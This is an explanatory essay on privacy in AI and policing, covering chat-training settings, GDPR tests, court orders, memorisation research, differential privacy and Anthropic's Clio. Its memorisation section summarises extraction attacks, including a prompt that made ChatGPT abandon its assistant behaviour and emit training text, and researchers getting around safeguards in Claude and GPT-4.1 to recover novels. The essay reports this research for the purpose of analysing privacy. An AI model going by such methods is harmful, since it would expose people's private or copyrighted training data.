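The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals mainly with predictions about individuals. Lum and Isaac describe an example from Chicago. In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record, but he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the police had compiled from arrest data and locations.

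Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a system that also considers other evidence may not be covered. The article also exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

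Place-based prediction generally falls outside the ban because it doesn't assess a particular person, as the European Commission's guidelines on the article also state. That reasoning wouldn't cover a system that used Ruth's address to calculate a risk score for her. The Act's list of high-risk police systems, which carry extra duties, doesn't mention forecasts about places. But it includes some systems that assess the past criminal behaviour of "groups", so it's arguable whether some place-based forecasts are covered.

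The Act doesn't apply to police forces in Britain. The UK government wants an AI-based crime map operating across England and Wales by 2030. The map would use data about individuals to make predictions about places, drawing on data shared by police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". In *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, UKRI, the public body that funds the research, lists knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour as the crimes the map should cover.

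The government launched the project in August 2025 and put an initial £4 million into prototypes. According to *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*, a second phase will develop the national map. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police forces also plan to share much more intelligence with one another. They are developing tools with the software company Palantir to analyse data extracted from mobile phones. This data comes from particular people's devices and reveals much more than an operator's aggregate counts.

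The Open Rights Group, which campaigned against EE's data sales in 2013, now wants to ban predictive policing. On its campaign page, *End Pre-Crime*, the group asks people to sign a petition and lobby their local councillors. It argues that people have a right to be presumed innocent, and that forecasts built on flawed police data lead to more racist policing. The first argument applies mainly to systems like Chicago's heat list, since marking an area on a map doesn't accuse anyone in particular. The second also applies to maps. It is stronger for drug offences and anti-social behaviour than for burglary, because records of the first two depend heavily on what officers choose to pursue.

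## Conversations as training data: settings, consent and retention

Phone operators avoided asking customers for permission by turning call records into counts, which the law can treat as anonymous. A developer that trains a model on conversations can't easily do the same, because the model learns from the words themselves, which often contain personal data. Most developers instead give users a setting that controls whether their conversations are used for training. The setting's default and exceptions matter more than its existence, because most people never change a default.

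### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to be more cautious than its competitors. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), the company did not train on customers' data by default, though it might use responses that users had rated thumbs up or down.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic changed this for its personal accounts (Free, Pro and Max), including when people use them with its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains that new users would choose at sign-up and existing users would see a pop-up. After 8 October, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The switch in the pop-up was already on. Users who wanted to refuse had to turn off "You can help improve Claude", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats, Here's How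 to Opt Out* (2025).

Anthropic describes this arrangement in two ways. Its policy for people who don't use its products refers to conversations where the user "has opted into" training. Its main privacy policy, in a July 2026 copy held by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, permits training "unless you opt out". The second description is more accurate, since someone who accepted the new terms without reading them would have agreed to training. Still, the pop-up was much better than EE's reliance on its privacy policy, because Claude's users at least saw a question.

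Suppose that Ruth Hale, the invented phone subscriber, has a personal Claude account. She leaves the switch on in October 2025 and turns it off the following March. The rules in Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* would apply to her conversations like this:

| Ruth's conversation | Can Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|
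| Finished in June 2025 and never reopened | No |
| Started in June 2025 and continued in November | Yes, apparently including the June messages |
| Used in a training run that began in February 2026 | It stays in that run and the resulting model, but Anthropic leaves it out of later runs |
| Held in April 2026, with the switch off | No, unless one of the next two rows applies |
| Held in April 2026 and rated thumbs down | Yes, the whole conversation |
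| Held in April 2026 and flagged by safety software | Yes, for safety systems and safety research |

Turning the switch off can't undo training that has already happened, because removing one conversation from a finished model would generally mean training the model again. Ruth could also have used an incognito chat, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude even when the switch is on.

With the change, Anthropic also announced that it would keep data for five years if users allowed training, and for the "existing 30-day data retention period" if they refused. The current version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* applies the 30 days to deleted chats, which Anthropic removes from its storage systems within that time. The document gives no fixed limit for chats that users neither delete nor allow Anthropic to train on. If safety software flags a conversation as breaking the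 rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven.

Before training, Anthropic separates each conversation from the user's ID and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes. Anything Ruth typed about her age, street or job could still identify her unless the filter catches it. The policy copied by ConductAtlas also allows Anthropic to reconnect flagged conversations to the user in order to enforce its rules.

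### The other large developers

OpenAI's rules for personal accounts are similar. *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. After users opt out, OpenAI won't train on their new conversations, but it may still use a whole conversation if they rate an answer in it. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI says using these sessions helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse.

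Google uses one setting, Keep Activity, to control both chat history and model training. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google saves users' chats while the setting is on and uses them to train models, and human reviewers read some of them. Turning it off stops the training, but new chats no longer appear in the user's history and Gemini, Google's AI model, loses access to services such as Google Workspace. Users who refuse training therefore lose more than they need to, since ChatGPT users can refuse it and keep their history.

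| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to refuse training | Turn off a switch | Turn off a switch | Turn off Keep Activity and lose chat history |
| What the developer may still train on | Rated chats, and flagged chats for safety work | Rated chats and Daybreak sessions | Recent chats sent with feedback |
| Retention of ordinary chats | Up to 5 years for training | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
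| After the user deletes a chat | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Google keeps reviewed chats for up to 3 years |

De-identification can reduce users' control over their data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, so it doesn't delete those chats when users clear their history. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule exempts chats it has already de-identified and separated from an account. If Ruth asked for such a chat back, the company might be unable to find it, even though a neighbour who read it might recognise her.

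Google protects location much more strictly than text. It stores a user's location with their chats only as an area of more than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users, a far larger minimum than EE's or Telefónica's. But the threshold doesn't apply to what people type, so if a user asks about a clinic on Elm Road, the stored chat still includes the street name.

Meta also trains on people's interactions with its AI features, which it says allows "continuous improvement". To object, people submit a request through Meta's 2025 form instead of turning off a switch. Meta promises those who object that it won't use their public posts or AI interactions to develop its generative models in future.

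Roytburg (2025) reported that Meta would also use chats with Meta AI to select people's ads and recommendations from 16 December 2025. A setting that controls training therefore may not control every use of conversations that a user would want it to. Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats for ads.

Meta has developed a stronger protection, an incognito mode that processes messages in isolated hardware. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, Meta says the system loses access to messages when a session ends. If it works as described, users don't have to rely on the company to honour a setting. Meta launched it in May 2026, but it was still being rolled out in August.

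Business customers get better terms. Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to Claude for Work, its government and education services, or its API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API by default. The developer normally won't train on a question Ruth asks through her hospital's account, but it may train on the same question if she asks it through her personal account.

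Companies have trade secrets and lawyers, so they can insist on this. But the protection belongs to the employer and doesn't give Ruth privacy from the hospital. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the administrators of a business account may be able to read its users' content.

### What the Stanford study found

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (September 2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, they recorded what data each company collected, whether it trained on chats, and how long it kept them.

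All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep them indefinitely. The data could include health information, biometric data and uploaded files. Four of the companies appeared to include children's chats. King and colleagues recommended that developers ask people to opt in to training, and that developers filter personal information out of chats by default.

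The study shows what the companies' policies permit, which may be more than the companies actually do. A developer might discard most chats or remove nearly all the personal details before training. But King and colleagues found that the policies often left out essential information, so users can't tell whether a developer does either.

### Why developers want real conversations

Real conversations show developers what people want from a model and where it fails. If a user rejects two versions of a program and accepts the third, developers can learn something about quality that is hard to learn from a web page. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* cites exposure to "real-world problems and data" as a reason models improve. Anthropic gives a similar reason for improvements in coding and reasoning, and adds that the data will help its safety software catch abuse and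 flag fewer harmless conversations.

*Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news article about the 2025 change, is more cynical, arguing that Anthropic, like its competitors, "needs data more than it needs people to have fuzzy feelings about its brand". The commercial motive is obvious, but it doesn't disprove the benefits to users.

Anthropic's safety argument is weaker than it appears, because the company can use flagged conversations whatever setting the user chooses. Users who allow training mainly add conversations that the company's software did not flag. Some of these would be useful because they include abuse the software missed, but finding a few missed cases doesn't obviously require training a general-purpose model on everyone else's chats.

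It's also unclear how much developers need ordinary users' conversations. Anthropic was selling capable models before it changed its default, and it already had conversations from paid workers and volunteers. Those people may ask different questions from the public, so real chats probably improve a model. The companies have not published a comparison showing how much, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the improvement justifies the default.

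### Legitimate interests and the three-step test

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49*, a 2019 case about website cookies, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Developers who leave training on by default therefore need another legal basis under the GDPR. The usual one is legitimate interests, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason and people's rights don't outweigh it.

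OpenAI and Google both rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training in Europe. But OpenAI asks for consent before using a person's past chats to personalise ads, and Google asks before using a person's voice recordings to improve its services, so both companies can evidently build an opt-in when they think they have to.

The ePrivacy rules don't let phone operators rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing traffic data. In this respect, European law is stricter about the time and place of Ruth's phone calls than about much of what she types to an AI model.

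The EDPB explained how the legitimate-interests test applies to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. A developer has to pass three steps. Here they are applied to training on Ruth's conversations:

1. **Is there a legitimate interest?** It must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. Training a better assistant would therefore probably pass, while "improving our services" is rather vague.
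2. **Is the use necessary?** Training on the data must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The developer should consider whether it could use less personal data or none. For Ruth's chats, the alternatives include conversations from volunteers, invented conversations, and real ones with the personal details removed.
3. **Do Ruth's interests outweigh the developer's?** This depends on how sensitive the data is, what could happen to her, and whether she could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean people expect it. Safeguards count in the developer's favour, such as removing identifiers, leaving time between collection and training, and letting people object without giving a reason.

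A question about a spreadsheet formula would probably pass all three steps. If Ruth describes her marriage or a debt, the third step is much harder to pass, even if the developer has told her about training. For information about her health, passing the test isn't enough. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using health data and other especially sensitive categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. This is a serious problem for developers, because people often ask AI models about their health and no filter will catch every mention.

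The opinion gives regulators a common method but leaves them to decide each case. The necessity step could be demanding if regulators ask developers to show that the alternatives don't work, but it will stop very little if regulators accept that more data is always useful.

### The Cologne ruling and the Digital Omnibus

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, applied the test to Meta on 23 May 2025. It refused a request from North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer organisation for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court held that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective, less intrusive way to do so. It also took into account that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed direct identifiers, and that users could object.

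The court also considered posts that contain sensitive information about someone other than the author. It took the view that the Article 9 prohibition would apply to that person's data only once they asked Meta to remove it. This makes large-scale training workable but gives little protection to people who don't know they appear in the data.

The decision only weakly supports training on private conversations. The court made it in urgent proceedings, without a full trial. It also relied heavily on the fact that anyone could already read the posts, which isn't true of the questions a person asks a chatbot about an embarrassing illness.

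The European Commission proposed to settle some of these questions in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law presented on 19 November 2025. The package needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Three of the proposals bear directly on training:

- A new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh people's rights, and everyone would have an unconditional right to object.
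- A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing it.
- A narrower definition of personal data would make it explicit that whether information is personal can depend on who holds it.

The first proposal would change less than it might seem, since the EDPB had already accepted that legitimate interests could justify AI training. The second would help developers more, because it addresses the main legal obstacle to using ordinary conversations. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition because they thought it would weaken protection.

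### People whom users write about

Suppose Ruth has no account with any developer, but her sister asks a chatbot for advice about Ruth's drinking and gives Ruth's name, age and employer. Ruth was never asked for consent, and only her sister can change the training setting. Separating the chat from the account removes the sister's ID but may leave Ruth's name in the text. A call detail record also includes the person called, whom the operator never asked for consent, but it contains only their number and a few facts about the call.

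Developers know about this problem and largely leave it to users. Anthropic's policy, in the ConductAtlas copy, makes users responsible for having the rights and permissions needed for what they enter. Google asks people to get permission before recording others in a live chat. Few people will ask a relative's permission before seeking advice about them, and in some cases asking would be dangerous, such as when they want help leaving a violent partner.

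Meta's policies are more explicit about using information on other people. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) reports that Facebook will record what others tell Meta's AI about a user. Meta also warns in its objection form that it may still process information about people who have objected or don't use its products, for example if they appear in someone else's public photo. OpenAI lets users upload their phone's address book, which includes the contact details of people who don't use OpenAI's services.

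Anthropic says in its policy for non-users that they may be able to request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion or object to its use, but that these rights are limited and requests involving training data are complex. To make such a request, Ruth would first have to suspect that her sister had written about her. Anthropic would then have to find the right Ruth in conversations it had separated from the users who wrote them, and confirming a match could reveal her sister's private chat.

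Asking everyone mentioned in a conversation for consent is therefore impossible, and often undesirable. Developers would help people like Ruth more by removing names and other identifying details before training, or by leaving out conversations that are mainly about someone else's private life. The user's consent is a poor justification for including such conversations, because the user has no authority to give away another person's privacy.

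### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

A training setting also doesn't affect what a court can demand. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether the model reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025.

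The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying information. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

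The judges reasoned that the publishers needed ordinary conversations as well as ones that quoted their articles, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. A confidentiality order limited who could see the conversations and what they could do with them, whereas Netflix published its data. But even after OpenAI removes identifying information, a sample of 20 million conversations will probably include some that reveal who wrote them.

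None of the people in the sample agreed to this use, and those who had turned off training were not exempt. OpenAI tells users in its privacy policy that it may keep and disclose data when the law requires it, but they can't refuse. OpenAI said the order did not affect its business and API customers, so the conversations that went to the publishers' lawyers came from users whose default training settings protected them less.

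## What a trained language model can repeat

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including names and phone numbers, even though a model trained on conversations doesn't store them as files that someone could open. How easily a model reproduces training text affects how much users risk by leaving on a setting that allows training on their conversations. In Europe, this can also determine whether privacy law applies to the model itself.

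### How learning to predict text leads to storing it

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss:

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to xᵢ, the token that came next, based on the tokens before it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the perfect solution to this task is to memorise what follows every passage in the training set. Developers use so much text that a model reduces its loss mostly by learning grammar, facts and style, which help it predict many passages, but it can still memorise some particular passages.

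Suppose the training text includes "Ruth Hale's number is 07700 900142", and the number takes up six tokens. Given the prompt "Ruth Hale's number is", the model's chance of producing the number is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the six tokens. If the model has learned only what phone numbers look like, it might give each token a probability of 0.01, which makes the chance one in a trillion. If it has memorised the number and gives each token 0.95, the chance is 74%.

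In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes memorisation more likely. They gave models from the GPT-Neo family the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the models exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words). A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Repetition in the training data and longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

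Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. The largest model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates of 0.1% to 10% for language models, which are averages for particular models and methods.

The repeats can all be in a single document. One document in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, listed the same web addresses over and over. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

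Unusual strings provide the clearest proof of memorisation, because a model can't guess them from general knowledge. GPT-2 reproduced a random 87-character string that occurred ten times in a single document, so being meaningless doesn't prevent a phone number from being memorised. This doesn't show that models memorise unusual strings more readily than ordinary text, and most of the text recovered from GPT-2 was commonplace, such as news and software licences.

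### What researchers have extracted

In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text and selected 1,800 samples that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict. OpenAI checked them against the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Of these, 46 were non-news text that named people, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 also combined memorised facts incorrectly. One sample described a real murder but named the victim of a different crime as the killer.

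Training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant hid the text it had memorised but did not remove it. The model at first appeared to have memorised almost nothing. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text.

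In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but a plain request worked on Gemini and Grok.

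Most of the attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, and the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. A famous novel is also very different from a conversation that occurs once, because people quote and copy the novel all over the web.

A language model can sometimes reproduce text it hasn't memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

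Conversely, they found that a model can give a training passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text, but still one so low that nobody would ever see the model produce it. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the text is absent.

The closest experiment to training on users' conversations involved booking assistants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on customers' dialogues. These assistants learn to write a structured summary of each request, such as the restaurant, time, phone number and size of the party. The researchers generated many summaries and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data. The table shows the highest share of top-ranked candidates that really did:

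| What the attacker started with | Single details | Complete summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 26% |
| Part of a summary | 100% | Over 70% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't extract the customers' own words, because training rewarded the assistants only for predicting summaries and answers. A chatbot developer could likewise train only on the model's side of each conversation. That would help, but the model's answers often repeat what the user wrote, as the summaries did. The attack also required access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

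How a developer fine-tunes a model also affects how easily sensitive information can be extracted from it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply as sensitive information recurs in the fine-tuning data. The number of repeats needed varies so much between models and training runs that no single limit is safe for all of them. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models strongly resisted extraction after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

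None of these experiments recovered a user's private chat from a commercial chatbot. But outsiders would struggle to confirm such a leak because they can't see the conversations that developers train on.

### Why the London crime model couldn't repeat anyone's words

The random forest in the London crime study consists of yes-or-no tests on 68 numbers for each cell. Someone with a copy could read every test and perhaps work out something about a few cells, but they would find no names or sentences, because the training data had none. If anyone could learn about Ruth from the London data, it would be from the hourly counts, and training the forest on them added little risk to her privacy.

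A language model trained on chats learns from individual people's words and produces text itself. Its users can therefore receive someone else's information without access to the original conversations.

### Removing text before training and hiding it afterwards

Developers remove duplicate text before training because repetition encourages memorisation. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but this did not remove strings repeated within a document. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, two models trained on deduplicated data even produced slightly more memorised text than models of the same size trained on the original data.

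In conversations, exact duplicates are a smaller problem than facts repeated in different words. If Ruth mentions her diagnosis in 40 chats, she will probably word it differently each time, so software that removes repeated passages will keep all 40 mentions.

Developers can also filter out personal details. This works best for details with a standard format, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and less well for descriptions in ordinary words.

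After the initial training, a developer can block answers that match known training text or train the model to refuse requests for it. These measures reduce accidental leaks, but researchers got past the protections in the ChatGPT and book experiments. An exact-match filter also misses the same fact when it is worded differently, and someone who has a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

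Unlearning means altering a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. It is attractive because retraining from scratch is expensive. But no single parameter in a model holds Ruth's phone number. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, warns that developers can't adjust specific parameters without risking the model's overall performance.

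Text that a model has stopped producing can also return. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning activated word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. A failed extraction doesn't prove that text is gone, so a developer would struggle to show Ruth that unlearning had worked.

### Differentially private training and VaultGemma

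Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a result, can be applied to training as well as to counts. The usual method works like this:

1. Take a random batch of training examples and calculate separately how each one would change the model's parameters.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit, C.
3. Add up the changes, then add random noise in proportion to C.
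4. Divide by the size of the batch, update the model and repeat with another batch.

If gᵢ is the change from example i, |gᵢ| is its size and B is the number of examples in the batch, the update is

(1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise]

The limit C caps what one record can contribute, as Δ did for phone counts. Larger batches help because they spread the noise over more examples.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The model has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained this way from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. With ε = 2, one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a passage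 was in the training data could become at most 88% sure.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that fact, but it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

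Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. By the simplest calculation, the limit for a sequence that occurs seven times rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which provides no real protection.

This would be a serious weakness for conversations, because people discuss the same illness or divorce across many chats. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where the developer knows whose data is whose. AI developers usually know this because people chat through accounts. But a developer that removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, would have to keep some code that links each person's chats.

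The table compares VaultGemma's test scores with those of a similar Google model trained without differential privacy and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

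Google describes the result as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training recipe may also explain some of the gap. The largest loss is in general knowledge, probably because training that stops a model from storing one person's phone number also makes it harder for the model to store a public fact that few documents mention.

Google tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, although it found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested about 15,000 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

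This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. The model may also have produced some of the 7.6% by ordinary prediction. Diwan and colleagues excluded simple repetition, but they had no access to VaultGemma's training data and didn't compare the result with passages the model had never seen. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 experiments, GPT-2 completed about 6% of test passages from the Pile, though it had trained on a different dataset.

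A developer could instead train on public text as usual and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on conversations. The VaultGemma report criticises this approach because it leaves the original training text unprotected. That is a fair objection to calling the whole model private, but it matters less if the aim is to protect users' chats and those chats appear only in the fine-tuning data.

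### Whether the model itself contains personal data

If a model contains personal data, a developer needs a legal basis for running it as well as for training it. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that trained models are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from it is insignificant, whether someone extracts the data directly or gets it through prompts, deliberately or by accident. As with phone data, regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

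Some models can't pass, and the opinion gives the example of one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Other developers have to provide evidence, such as how they filtered the data, whether they used differential privacy and which attacks they tested. Passing an attack test counts only as evidence that the model resists that kind of attack. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

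The Hamburg authority had reached the opposite conclusion on 15 July 2024, in a paper that Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called controversial. The authority argued that language models don't store personal data, because they store only mathematical relationships between pieces of words. The name "Mia Müller", for example, is broken into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The authority added that extracting training data usually takes a deliberate attack, which may be illegal or require disproportionate effort.

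The argument about pieces is weak because pieces that don't identify anyone on their own can do so in the right order. Letters identify a person when they spell a name, and a model that has memorised the name can reproduce that order. A model that had learned only general patterns could hardly have reproduced nearly all of a novel.

The argument that extraction takes effort is better. An attacker who gets a plausible sentence about Ruth usually can't tell whether the model memorised or invented it, and can't check a private chat against the web. But a neighbour might know enough to recognise it, and the $200 attack on ChatGPT shows that extraction isn't always expensive.

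The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information also cites Denmark's regulator, which compared an AI model to a statistical report based on personal data. The comparison fits the London random forest much better than a language model that can repeat its training text. Germany's federal data-protection authority, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

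In Hamburg's view, a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, a company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer obtained and used the training data lawfully.

### What deletion can achieve after training

If Ruth deletes a chat that a developer has already used for training, the trained model doesn't change. Deleting the chat is still worthwhile, because the stored copy is complete and identifies her account, while the model probably can't repeat a detail that occurred only once. But some risk remains, since GPT-2 could still reproduce material that had disappeared from its source websites, and Carlini and colleagues warned that models could become unintentional archives of removed data.

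If the model repeats something about her, Ruth can ask the developer to block it. The Hamburg authority accepts that people can demand erasure of an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model itself. The EDPB's approach lets regulators go further when a model isn't anonymous, by choosing any measures that are appropriate and proportionate. The surest remedy is to train a new model without Ruth's chat and retire the old one.

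Developers replace their models regularly, so a memorised chat may not stay available for long. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's interface. But if a developer has released a model for download, people can keep using their copies after the developer deletes Ruth's chat and its own copy of the model.

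## Anthropic's Clio: studying conversations in aggregate

Developers can also study conversations in aggregate without training a model on them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to do this. Anthropic (2026) has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, but most research about it uses the old name.

AI models do all the reading and sorting, so researchers never see the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

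### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Ruth Hale, the invented phone subscriber, writes to Claude: "I'm 63 and work at the hospital near Elm Road. My ankles have swollen since I started new blood pressure tablets. Should I stop taking them?" When Anthropic uses Clio for research, her message goes through five steps:

1. A small Claude model answers set questions about the conversation. For the language, it answers "English". For the request, it writes a sentence such as "The user asked whether to stop taking a blood pressure drug because of swollen ankles." Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
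2. Another program turns that sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called k-means then sorts the sentences into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Ruth's sentence ends up in a group of 400 about the side effects of medicines.
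3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting accounts prevents one person with many chats from forming a group alone. Ruth's group is big enough to keep.
4. A more capable Claude model reads 50 random sentences from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a short name, such as "Advise on side effects of medication", and a two-sentence description.
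5. A model checks the name and description for private information and scores them from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (entirely general). The software removes groups that score 1 or 2.

The software also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so a researcher might find Ruth's group under "Answer health questions". In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right.

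Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum group size. They also keep the number of groups secret, because people who run abusive accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

### The 2024 privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections on 5,000 real conversations, using the checker from step 5 to score the material at three points. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which means they could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the finished group descriptions scored 5, and the few others scored 4.

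These results depend on the checker's accuracy. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Tamkin and colleagues made the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions. A checker could do well on those and still miss a person who can be identified from a combination of a few ordinary facts. The scale also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. One of the examples in the checker's instructions gives the highest score to a description of a user's suicidal thoughts, because it names nobody.

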